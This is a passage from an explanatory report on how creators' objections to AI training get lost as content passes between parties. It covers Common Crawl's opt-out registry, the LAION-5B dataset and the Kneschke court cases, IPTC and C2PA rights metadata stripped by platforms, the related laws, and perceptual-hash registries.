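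The letter also quotes terms that require users to indemnify Common Crawl (cover the cost of legal claims against it) if they use its content for AI training. The clause shows that Common Crawl expected people to train AI on the archive. The Alliance goes too far in reading it as a tacit admission that such training is unlawful, because organisations often seek indemnities against claims they expect to win.

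A ban on AI uses would probably achieve less than the Alliance hopes. Common Crawl doesn't own the copyright in the pages, so the ban would be a contract that binds only those who agree to it, and someone who downloads C4 from Hugging Face may never have done so.

In June 2026 another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" and that Common Crawl should therefore have asked before copying anything. The group also alleges that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying with publishers' instructions, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. The group's lawyers were considering whether such statements were misrepresentation.

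Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. That same week, he told Common Crawl's forum in *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) that work on the registry was continuing and that the organisation was taking part in the IETF's work on preferences. Common Crawl has published a crawl every month since, and the one for November 2026 contains 2.2 billion pages. No headline on its blog since April mentions the letters or any removals. It has also begun putting parts of the archive on Hugging Face, which creates another set of copies to clean if it ever deletes anything.

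### A registry without instructions

The Opt-Out Registry lists the websites whose owners have sent Common Crawl legal requests. Common Crawl (2025) said that many downstream users did not know about these requests and that it wanted to alert them. The registry is an improvement because a researcher working with pages from 2019 can now learn that the publisher objected in 2023, information the 2019 files could not contain.

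But Common Crawl doesn't ask users to do anything in the announcement. It describes the listed material as content that owners want excluded "from our crawls", which concerns only Common Crawl's own conduct. A dataset builder could read the whole list and reasonably conclude that Common Crawl had already acted on the owners' requests. The News Media Alliance wants a clear warning against unauthorised use, along with contact details for publishers who sell licences. It also points out that the registry is one of 27 sub-sections at the bottom of the home page.

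In their public exchanges, neither Common Crawl nor the publishers have named a developer who filters by the registry. Datasets built before September 2025, such as C4, could not have used it.

The list also has gaps. A small newspaper that blocks CCBot but never sends a legal letter isn't on it, even if the archive contains ten years of its articles. And like robots.txt, the list goes by domain, so it misses articles republished on other domains. Users could partly fill the first gap by checking old pages against the newest robots.txt files in the archive, as the Wayback Machine once did. The results would be approximate, since a domain may have changed hands after the pages were archived.

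A European project that builds an open web index has a better design for passing preferences on. A publisher can refuse the training of generative models but remain in search by adding a `GenAI` group to its robots.txt. OpenWebSearch.EU's *Opting-Out* explains that the project forwards this choice in a metadata field to everyone who uses its index or other data, so they don't have to find a separate list. However, the field can only be true or false, with no equivalent of the IETF draft's "unknown", and the next dataset builder can drop it.

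The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* proposed that AI developers support dedicated intermediaries to filter Common Crawl and keep the filtered versions up to date. An intermediary could apply the registry once for many users, but it would still depend on developers to fetch the new version and stop using the old one.

### The European duty to tell recipients

European data protection law makes whoever passed personal data on responsible for telling others about an erasure request. Under Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that erases personal data at someone's request must tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also say who the recipients are. If the organisation has made the data public, Article 17 also requires it to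 take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such a chain in *Proximus* (2022), a case about telephone directories. A subscriber asked Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, to leave their details out of its directories. Proximus complied, but the details reappeared after a routine update from the subscriber's own operator. The court held that Proximus had to pass on the withdrawal of consent to the operator that had supplied the details and to the other directory providers it had sent them to, so the subscriber didn't have to trace each copy.

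News publishers can't use the GDPR to withdraw their articles, because it protects personal data, not copyright. A person named in an article might be able to, but the regulation has exceptions for freedom of expression and for archiving in the public interest.

Common Crawl would also struggle to follow the same model voluntarily. Anyone can download its files without an account, so it has no list of recipients to notify. It could require users to register and to check a dated list of removals before each new use, but registration would make the archive less open. Notices would also have to reach people who got the data from somebody else, such as those who downloaded C4, and recipients would still have to delete the content themselves.

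### Publishers shut out the Internet Archive

Some publishers have responded by keeping archives out altogether. Techdirt reported in June 2026, citing Nieman Lab, that The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. had begun blocking the Internet Archive because they feared AI companies would take training data from its collections. By then, more than 340 American local news sites were limiting the archive's access. Five of the country's seven largest local newspaper companies owned many of these sites.

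Blocking Common Crawl as a precaution has a serious downside, because an outside archive may have the only public copy of a local paper's articles after the paper closes or takes them down. A publisher that allows archiving can still negotiate with AI companies later, but nobody can archive a page that has already disappeared. Blocking also doesn't affect the articles that Common Crawl has already collected.

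The publishers' fear is understandable, because they have no dependable way to let an archive keep an article while stopping the next recipient from training on it. An archive could reduce the risk by showing readers individual pages and refusing bulk downloads. That might suit the Wayback Machine, which people mostly use to look up single pages, but Common Crawl exists mainly to provide bulk downloads.

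## LAION-5B and the photographer who sued over its use of his picture

LAION-5B is an image dataset built from Common Crawl. It is a table of 5.85 billion rows, each with the web address of a picture and a caption, but not the picture itself. LAION, a German non-profit association, gives the table away. Developers have to download the pictures from the listed addresses, as the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion did.

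One address led to a photograph by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin. Kneschke had licensed it to an agency, identified by the law firm CMS as Bigstock, which displayed a watermarked preview on its website. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge quotes the agency's terms, which prohibited using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose, including downloading and scraping. The terms had been online since at least 13 January 2021, and LAION's software downloaded the preview in the second half of that year. The objection therefore came before the download, unlike a newspaper's decision to block Common Crawl years after its articles entered the archive.

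### From the agency's website to LAION's table

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION made the table. LAION started with Common Crawl's metadata files, which include the image tags from each page's code. Where a tag had alt text (a description meant for screen readers and search engines), LAION stored that text as the caption, along with the image's address. About 300 small cloud servers then downloaded the images, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.

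LAION next compared each image with its caption using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers. The *cosine similarity* of two lists approaches 1 as they point more nearly in the same direction. LAION discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. Kneschke's photograph passed, perhaps because stock agencies caption their pictures carefully so that buyers can find them. He sued over the copy that LAION made for this comparison.

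At that speed only software could have checked for objections, and Schuhmann and colleagues describe no step that did so. Their list of the table's fields shows what LAION kept:

| Information about a picture | In LAION-5B? |
|---|---|
| Identification number | Yes |
| Address of the image file | Yes |
| Caption | Yes |
| Height and width | Yes |
| Similarity of image and caption | Yes |
| Estimated chance of a watermark, and of unsafe content | Yes |
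| Address of the page that showed the picture | No |
| Author, licence or terms of use | No |
| Date of the download | No |

The list confirms Spawning's account of the dataset in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*. Spawning, a company that built opt-out tools, wrote that LAION-5B has no column for the page where a link came from, so the picture's origin, ownership and licensing are lost.

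LAION could have kept the page's address, because Common Crawl's metadata is organised by page. *LAION-400M* (2021), the paper on its smaller, earlier dataset, lists the type of Creative Commons licence, where there was one, among the details given for each picture. That field would not have captured an agency's terms, but it shows that LAION had once considered permissions worth recording.

### What a developer can learn from a row

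A developer who downloads the table can see the name of the server hosting the image. If the name is the agency's own, the developer can visit its website and look for its current terms. If the agency keeps its pictures on another company's server, the name may not identify the agency. If a blog displayed the picture by linking to the agency's file, the developer can't tell from the row whether Common Crawl found the link on the blog or on the agency's site.

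The watermark score is probably the most useful clue. A high score suggests that the picture is a preview from somebody who sells licences, and a cautious developer could leave out all such pictures. But the developer can't tell the seller's terms from the score, and pictures without a watermark may have equally strict terms.

Most developers will not investigate any of this. According to Spawning, the programs that download training images go straight to the image server and usually don't read robots.txt, partly because checking it for billions of links would add time and cost. A program could check once per server and reuse the answer, which would greatly reduce both, but Spawning is right that the programs go straight to the image server, so they never open the page that contained the agency's terms.

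With a list of links, unlike an archive of copied text, each developer has to return to the server for the picture, so an agency that changes its mind can still refuse the download or send a new notice with the file. The file at an address can also change; in Spawning's example, a link that once led to a picture of a cactus might later lead to one of a platypus.

Kneschke learned through Have I Been Trained?, Spawning's search tool, that his pictures were in the dataset. He asked LAION to remove them. Its lawyers replied that LAION "only maintains a database containing links" to public images and sent him an invoice for $1,000, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer Who Requested Removal* (2023). The reply described the database accurately, but deleting the entries for his pictures would still have kept later developers from finding them through it.

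Deleting rows is also much easier than cutting pages out of Common Crawl's archive. LAION deleted rows in 2024, after researchers discovered links to suspected child sexual abuse material. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION removed 2,236 links and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Anyone who had kept the original table still had the deleted ones.

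### Two exceptions in EU law

Kneschke sued in April 2023. LAION needed either permission or an exception to copyright to copy his picture, even for analysis. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 allows research organisations to copy works for scientific research, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to copy lawfully accessible works for mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use.

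Under Article 4(3), the rightholder must make the reservation in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means" for works online. The German version is stricter, because a reservation for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The duty applies to model providers, so it would not have covered LAION's work on the dataset even if the law had existed in 2021.

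Each new copy needs its own legal basis. If LAION is a research organisation, it may copy Kneschke's photograph whatever the agency's terms were. A company that later downloads the same photograph to build a commercial product cannot use the research exception and must rely on Article 4, under which a valid reservation by the agency would stop it. LAION could therefore ignore a statement that the next recipient might have to obey, and the table did not show that recipient the statement.

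The gap could widen. In *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for a European Commission consultation, Creative Commons asks for a right to publish the research datasets used in text and data mining, so that others can reproduce the results. That would help researchers, but it would also give recipients who depend on Article 4 access to more material collected under Article 3.

### Kneschke loses twice in Hamburg

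The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without consent but found that the research exception covered the copy. In the court's view, a dataset need not produce knowledge itself if it is a step towards later research. The court also noted that LAION had made the dataset available for free, and it did not matter that companies could use it too.

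The court did not have to decide whether Article 4 also protected LAION, but it commented on the question at length. It was inclined to accept terms written in plain language as machine-readable. It reasoned that developers should not be able to use the exception to build ever better text-reading models without having to use those models to read objections. It also thought that LAION might have had suitable software in 2021, since comparing pictures with their captions required a program that could process the captions.

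The point about captions is weak. CLIP measures how well a short description fits a picture. Success at that is little evidence of an ability to work out whether a ban on "applets, bots or the like" also prohibits text and data mining.

On 10 December 2025 the appeal court, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht), also ruled for LAION. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), LAION could rely on both exceptions. The court confirmed that LAION was doing research and found no private company with a decisive influence over the association. It also held that checking a picture against its caption is text and data mining, because it produces information about whether the two match.

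The judges did accept one of Kneschke's arguments, that the agency's reservation counted as his because he had used the agency to market his pictures. An author who can't edit a website's robots.txt may therefore be able to rely on an objection made by the company that runs the site. But the author then also depends on the company's choice of format, and Kneschke's case failed because of the format his agency used.

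### Why plain language was not enough for 2021

According to *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, a note by the law firm CMS, the appeal court read the agency's general ban on automated access as covering LAION's download, but objected to the ban's form. The court held that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can both load the text and interpret it well enough to leave the protected content out of an automated process.

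The clause was written in ordinary English under the heading "Usage", and its text was in the site's source code. It did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that the ban covered it. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that, according to the court, no program in 2021 could understand text well enough to do this.

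Other accounts describe a narrower finding. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, summarised the case in a press release, which CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) gives in translation. According to that summary, Kneschke had not demonstrated that the clause was machine-readable in the second half of 2021. Technology's Legal Edge describes the ruling in the same way. On this reading, the court found that Kneschke had not met his burden of proof and made no general finding about the software of 2021.

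The burden on Kneschke, the photographer, was heavy because he had to produce evidence about what software could do several years earlier, even though LAION was better placed to know which tools its engineers could have used. In the first court, he had cited only services available in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed since 2020 and could perhaps have interpreted the clause, but that would not show that it could automatically filter billions of links.

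There is also a case for making the rightholder show that a reservation is effective, since the rightholder is the one relying on it. The agency could probably have avoided the dispute by adding a few lines to robots.txt, but Kneschke could not add them himself.

### The Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule

Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice scheduled the hearing for 3 September 2026. The news site Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

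The Hamburg judges allowed this appeal because the legal questions were of fundamental importance, according to heise online's *AI Training*. The Federal Court reviews the law and does not re-examine all the facts. It could change the definition of "machine-readable" or decide that LAION should have carried the burden of proof, but it is unlikely to investigate what software could do in 2021.

Kneschke also has to defeat both exceptions to win. If the court agrees that LAION was doing scientific research, it can reject his claim without ruling on plain-language terms. Publishers and developers would then still have no decision from Germany's highest civil court on the issue that affects them most.

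The case also leaves open whether training a model counts as text and data mining, because Kneschke sued only over the download for the caption check. In a case now on appeal, a Munich court held in November 2025 that the German version of Article 4 covers compiling training data but not the training itself, according to the headnotes on Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database.

An adviser to the judges of the EU's Court of Justice has analysed the question in a non-binding opinion on a dispute between a Hungarian publisher and Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered the training questions hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discussed them anyway and concluded that training involves copying but does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably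 harm rightholders.

Whether Article 4 covers training will determine how much authors need opt-outs. If it does not, a developer needs permission or some other exception even for a picture whose author never objected. If it does, a valid opt-out may be the only thing that stops a commercial developer from using the picture, and losing that opt-out when the picture is passed on would do the author much more harm.

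### Can a language model read the terms now?

One reply to the Hamburg ruling is that its reasoning is already out of date. Current language models can easily recognise that the agency's clause forbids scraping, so authors should be able to object in ordinary words. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, a two-part commentary by an editor of the IETF's vocabulary draft, doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion about identical facts from 2025. The first Hamburg court pointed out that the AI Act's phrase about state-of-the-art technologies supports this view.

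Courts elsewhere in Europe have set different standards. The commentary describes a Danish ruling from October 2025 that accepted a website's public data policy that banned scraping or data mining. The Amsterdam court in the news monitoring case wanted a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice. Neither case was about AI training.

A developer could limit the cost of this approach by having a model read each website's terms once and applying the result to every picture there. Interpreting the terms is harder. The agency banned bots "for any purpose", which would include those of the search engines that bring it customers. A model would have to decide how literally to take the ban, and two developers could get different answers from the same page.

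According to Wolters Kluwer, LAION argued on appeal that a restriction is machine-readable only if software can find it, understand it and classify it without the risk of a mistake. That standard is too high, because even a strict format allows mistakes, such as a misspelled label. But LAION was right to separate finding the terms from understanding them, and finding them is the bigger problem for anyone who starts with LAION-5B.

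The agency's clause was on a separate page of its website, while the row in the table links to an image file. A language model can't interpret a page it hasn't been given. A developer could program it to visit the site's home page and search for the terms. This might work for an agency that hosts its own pictures, but it would fail for a picture on an unrelated company's server or a copy on a customer's site.

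LAION was in a much better position to use such a model, because it was working with metadata about the original pages. It could have checked each site's terms and recorded the result and the date in an extra column. Every later developer would then have received the agency's objection with the link, instead of having to reconstruct it.

### The EU's unfinished list of protocols

The European Commission has tried to reduce the uncertainty by getting publishers and AI companies to agree on which opt-out formats count. This effort builds on the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. They also promise to respect other machine-readable protocols if a standards body has adopted them, or if rightholders use them widely and the parties have generally agreed on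 them in EU-organised talks.

To prepare a list, the Commission opened a consultation on seven candidates in December 2025. Open Future, the think tank where Keller works, included the consultation's questions in its response, *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026). According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, the Commission planned to hold two workshops, then publish the agreed list and review it at least every two years.

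According to Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026), the first workshop took place in June 2026 and ended in disagreement, so the Commission delayed the second. *Copyright & AI* argues the technology industry's side and complains that the Commission excluded the industry's trade associations. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, also reports strong disagreement in the consultation.

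The Commission does not appear to have published the list. On 19 October 2026 Creative Commons still named "No agreed standard" as a problem with opt-outs and proposed that the EU develop a standard and a registry.

Even a finished list might do little for copies. This is a central issue for stock photographers, because agencies sell pictures so that customers will publish them elsewhere. Open Future had experience with five of the seven candidates, and they would treat a copy on a customer's website as follows:

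| Protocol | Where the preference is | Does it reach the customer's copy? |
|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | On the website | No |
| ai.txt | On the website | No, and nobody seems to maintain it |
| C2PA assertions | In the file's metadata | Yes, until software strips the metadata |
| Spawning's Do Not Train registry | In a registry of media addresses | Only if someone registers the copy's address, and nobody seems to maintain it |
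| TDM·AI | In a registry that uses codes computed from the content | Potentially, but it is not yet in active use |

Open Future had no experience with the other two candidates, JPEG Trust and Open Rights Data Exchange.

Disruptive Competition Project, an industry group, says the Commission gave most attention to two protocols, TDMRep and one from the Creator Assertions Working Group that builds on C2PA. The group objects that TDMRep adds nothing to what robots.txt can do by location, and objects to C2PA partly because metadata can be stripped. It has an obvious interest in fewer obligations, but Open Future, which supports opt-outs, shares the concern about stripping. Of the five protocols in the table, only TDM·AI is designed to recognise a copy that has lost its metadata and moved to an unregistered address.

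None of these protocols would have stopped LAION if the research exception covers its work, but they could matter for a company that later downloads the pictures for a commercial model. If that company has signed the code, it is arguably using a crawler when it fetches pictures from LAION's links, so its promises about robots.txt and other agreed protocols should apply to each download.

The code requires less of the company if it receives a ready-made image collection from someone else. Its specific commitments cover crawlers that a signatory uses or has others use on its behalf. For content that third parties have scraped, the code states only that EU copyright law still applies. The company may still have a legal duty to respect the agency's reservation, but the code gives it no way to find out that the reservation exists.

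## Rights notices inside image files, and platforms that remove them

The stock agency's objection stayed on its website, while LAION's table linked developers directly to the picture. An objection inside the image file would have reached everyone who downloaded it, unless software had removed it first. An embedded notice also suits people who can't edit a robots.txt file, which the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) gave as a reason for developing one. IPTC is a consortium of news agencies and media companies that sets technical standards for news, including the fields for captions, credits and copyright notices inside photographs.

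### The Data Mining field and the C2PA manifest

In October 2023 IPTC approved a field called "Data Mining". Its values come from the PLUS Coalition, which standardises licensing information for pictures. A photographer can allow data mining, prohibit it altogether, or prohibit it only for AI training or only for generative AI training (IPTC, 2023). Another value prohibits everything except indexing by public search engines. A photographer can also refer to a second field that states conditions in ordinary words, such as "academic purposes only". Such conditions raise the same problem of interpretation as the Hamburg case. According to a notice in the specification, a missing prohibition does not mean permission, and local law may overrule the chosen value.

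Photographers need software that can write the IPTC "Data Mining" field. Camera Bits' *Now in Photo Mechanic* describes a menu for it in Photo Mechanic, a program for captioning and sorting photographs. In July 2024, the chairman of FREELENS, a German association with over 2,000 photographers, was still asking Adobe to add an option for it, in a forum post titled *P: Add Metadata option for IPTC Field "Data Mining"*.

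A C2PA manifest is a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google, publishes the format, which is better known as Content Credentials.

To make a manifest, a camera or editing program computes a hash, a short code that depends on every byte it covers. It stores the hash with a set of statements called assertions, which may give the camera model, the edits or the use of AI. It then signs this record with a secret key, and a certificate identifies the key's holder. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature, and the check should fail if the picture or the record has been changed. This kind of hash is much stricter than the fingerprints used in registries.

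A manifest can include an assertion about AI training, but this assertion is no longer part of the C2PA standard. Older documentation from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led project, lists separate entries for data mining, AI training, generative AI training and AI inference, each with the value `allowed`, `notAllowed` or `constrained`. In March 2024 Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol told a mailing list that a new group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), had taken over the assertion and that nothing had changed technically (Rosenthol, 2024). However, CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* changed the labels' prefix from `c2pa.` to `cawg.`, so a program that looks only for the old labels will miss the new ones.

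The move still causes confusion. When the EU's consultation on opt-out formats listed "C2PA TDM Assertions", C2PA (2026) replied that its specification had no such standard assertion and that the subject was out of scope.

### One photograph, from upload to screenshot

Suppose the photographer puts both notices in her picture: a Data Mining value that prohibits generative AI training, and a signed manifest with CAWG's `notAllowed`. She then uploads it to a social network.

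If her browser sends the file unchanged, both notices reach the platform, which could store her preference with the post. But platforms rarely publish the file they receive. Instead, they show visitors smaller versions that they make for different screens.

Resizing an image produces a new file, and the resizing program may or may not copy the Data Mining field into it. On WordPress sites, for example, the result has depended on which image library the server uses. Copying the C2PA manifest is not enough, because its hash matches only the old bytes. A validator would report a mismatch, just as it would if someone had doctored the picture. A platform with C2PA software could instead sign a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient.

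Re-encoding means saving the picture again, usually with stronger compression. The bytes change even if nobody can see the difference, so the old hash no longer matches. The Data Mining field can survive if the software copies it.

A screenshot removes both notices. The phone saves the colours on its display as a new file without reading the original picture's metadata. Only information in the pixels can survive, such as a printed credit or an invisible watermark that links to a stored copy of the record. A crawler that finds the screenshot will record the photographer's preference as "unknown".

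### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the protected statements since signing. The signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

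A signature on a preference identifies who stated it but does not prove that they own the copyright. Someone who copies the photographer's picture could delete her manifest and sign a new one that allows training. The new signature would be valid, and a developer would have to work out whether the signer had any right to give permission. The Data Mining field has even less protection because it has no signature of its own, so anyone can change "prohibited" to "allowed" without leaving a trace.

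A signature may also protect less of the file than people expect. Golaszewski et al. (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves the location data out of the signed part so users can remove it later for privacy. The researchers inserted a false location, and the signature stayed valid. They also found images that one validator accepted and another rejected.

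An image may lack a manifest because the photographer never made one, a platform dropped it while resizing, or somebody removed it on purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence only when it is present. A developer therefore can't infer from a missing manifest that the photographer had no objection.

### What platforms and publishers do with embedded data

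In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, according to *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to open. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

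A larger test suggests that platforms have become better at reading the data but still don't pass it on. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026. Fifteen of the files had detectable marks of AI origin. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) as AI-made.

The researchers then downloaded what they could and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original marks. The marks that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect, including invisible watermarks, generally survived. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files, in ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. The platform can evidently attach a signed record to a processed file, so technical difficulty is a weak excuse for dropping the creator's record.

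Both tests involved AI-made files and marks of AI origin, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens to a photographer's objection. But the results probably apply to it too, because Meta AI writes its mark in XMP, the same metadata format that holds the Data Mining field, and a program that discards the whole XMP block will remove both.

Older tests checked rights information directly. IPTC (2016) tested 15 social media sites, and only Behance, a portfolio site, kept all the metadata, according to Wetpixel (2016). Website builders can also remove metadata. PetaPixel's *Squarespace* (2020) complained that Squarespace removed all XMP data even when customers had switched on metadata importing. The Data Mining field did not exist then, but Squarespace would have deleted it along with the other XMP data.

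Platforms may not read embedded data even when it survives. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos to five platforms in early 2026. From the results, IPTC (2026) concluded that Instagram seemed to check IPTC's field for AI origin but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked both but could not read Google's version of the C2PA data. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both formats, and photographers who want to state a preference have the same reason to do so.

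News publishers do little better than social platforms. Every month, IPTC checks the main photographs on recent articles from major publishers around the world. In November, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers. Only 9.9% had any IPTC data, and 0.54% had C2PA data.

IPTC's *About Metawatch* compares its results with a 2018 study by the company IMATAG. The share of images without any metadata rose from 80% in that study to 89.3% by September 2026, while the share with a credit or copyright notice barely changed, at about 8%. The difference in sampling is unlikely to explain the rise, because IPTC checks only the lead photograph, which is the most likely to have kept its credit, while IMATAG covered more of the images on each page. But IPTC usually can't tell whether a publisher removed the metadata or received the picture without it.

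Individual publishers differ sharply. The share of USA Today's images with credit data rose from 0% in 2019 to 95% in 2026, and nearly half of its images now have a link to the licensor. At the Washington Post, which had exposed social platforms for stripping metadata, the share fell from 31% to zero. In September 2026, the Chicago Tribune's photographs began to show captions, credits and a Data Mining preference after three months without any. Over four runs in 2026, nine publishers started embedding metadata and 18 stopped.

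Very few publishers attach a signed record of their AI preference to the picture itself. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* lists one user among 502 publishers, IPTC itself. In contrast, IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 41.3% of publishers block Common Crawl's crawler in robots.txt. Many newsrooms clearly object to AI crawling, but they say so on their websites and not in their pictures.

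### Smaller files and safer sources

One good reason for platforms to strip metadata is that it makes files larger, which adds up when a site serves small images billions of times. IPTC accepts this argument for thumbnails but asks publishers to keep the data on their larger lead images. The argument is weak for the Data Mining field, because the value covering generative AI training is only 62 characters long. A manifest is much larger because it also holds a signature and certificates.

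Privacy is a more serious reason to remove metadata. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that about 102,000 images in the CommonPool training dataset had GPS tags, and that many artist and camera-owner fields contained full names. People often don't know that their pictures include this information. A location can endanger a journalist's source, so IPTC does not penalise publishers for leaving locations out.

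Signed records create a similar risk. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker enters her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA-enabled software, and later wants to send footage to reporters anonymously. The record attached to the footage might identify her.

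A platform can quite easily remove the location from ordinary metadata and keep the rights information, because they are in separate fields. It could delete GPS data by default, keep the Data Mining value, and ask the uploader whether to publish their name. The name is harder to handle because a photographer may need it for credit, while a whistleblower may need to hide it. The Data Mining value doesn't identify anyone, so there is little privacy reason to delete it.

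Selective removal is harder with a manifest because deleting signed information breaks the signature. Leaving the location unsigned avoids this but allows the kind of forgery that Golaszewski et al. demonstrated. They suggest using additional signatures to handle such deletions.

### Laws on removing rights and provenance data

A platform that strips a file may remove both the creator's preference and a mark showing that AI made the content. American, Californian and EU rules treat the two very differently:

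| Rule | Creator's preference about AI training | Mark of AI origin |
|---|---|---|
| US law on copyright management information | Probably protected, if the remover had reason to expect infringement | Generally not protected |
| California's platform rules, from 1 January 2027 | Protected at most as part of a signed record | Protected |
| EU code on marking AI-generated content | Not protected | AI companies that sign must add it, but platforms are free to remove it |

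Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act prohibits intentionally removing copyright management information without authority. This information includes the author's name, the copyright owner's name, and the "terms and conditions for use of the work", so a Data Mining value plausibly qualifies. Copyright owners can sue, and courts can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

But the person who removed the information must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that doing so would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose real-estate software had dropped metadata from their pictures. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they had not shown that the company had reason to expect the removal to lead to infringement. A platform that strips metadata from every upload to save space could make the same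 defence. If courts decide that AI training is fair use, photographers also can't cite the training as the infringement that the removal helped to conceal. Article 7 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive has a similar knowledge requirement.

AB 853, a 2025 California law, prohibits large online platforms, "to the extent technically feasible", from knowingly stripping certain provenance data or digital signatures, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. The prohibition does not depend on infringement and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the definition, it applies to social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million unique monthly users, so most magazines' websites would fall outside it.

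On 30 September 2026 California enacted AB 2713, an amendment that left the date unchanged. The version published by CalMatters (2026) extends the prohibition to files that users download from a platform. It also makes clear that the duties to detect and display provenance do not require platforms to keep personal information.

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) protects "system provenance data", which is information about the device or service that made the content, or about the content's authenticity, that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. A photographer's name can be linked to her, and a Data Mining value describes neither the picture's origin nor its authenticity, so both appear to fall outside the prohibition.

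A CAWG assertion may be better protected because the prohibition also covers digital signatures, and a platform that keeps a signature valid will normally have to keep the statements it covers. That protection could end when the platform resizes the picture, since the old signature can't be valid for the new file. The photographer could not sue under this law either, because only government lawyers, such as the Attorney General, can seek its $5,000 penalties.

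In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help AI companies meet the AI Act's duty to mark what their systems generate. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains that signatories must in most cases combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single method is reliable enough. The Act's marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December.

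According to Slaughter and May, the code also requires signatories to forbid users to remove the marks, but it only encourages platforms to preserve them. The code does not help the photographer, because her picture came from a camera and her objection concerns what other people may do with it.

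## Registries that recognise a work wherever it appears

A screenshot of the photographer's picture contains none of her metadata, but it still looks like her picture. If she has registered the original's fingerprint with her objection to AI training, a developer who finds the screenshot can look up the objection without relying on the people who shared the picture to preserve her metadata.

A copyright owner can also change her mind later. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* points out that a new registry entry applies at once to copies that left the owner's control long ago. A newspaper that registered an objection in 2023 could therefore reach developers who use its articles from 2019, although the entry would not affect models they had already trained.

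### How a perceptual hash works

The exact hash in a C2PA manifest changes completely if a single pixel does, so it can only find identical files.

A *perceptual hash* is a fingerprint that changes little when the picture changes little. One simple kind shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. The program then compares each square with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it isn't. If the brightness values in the top row are 200, 190, 180, 120, 60, 50, 55, 70 and 90, the row becomes `11111000`, and the eight rows together give 64 bits.

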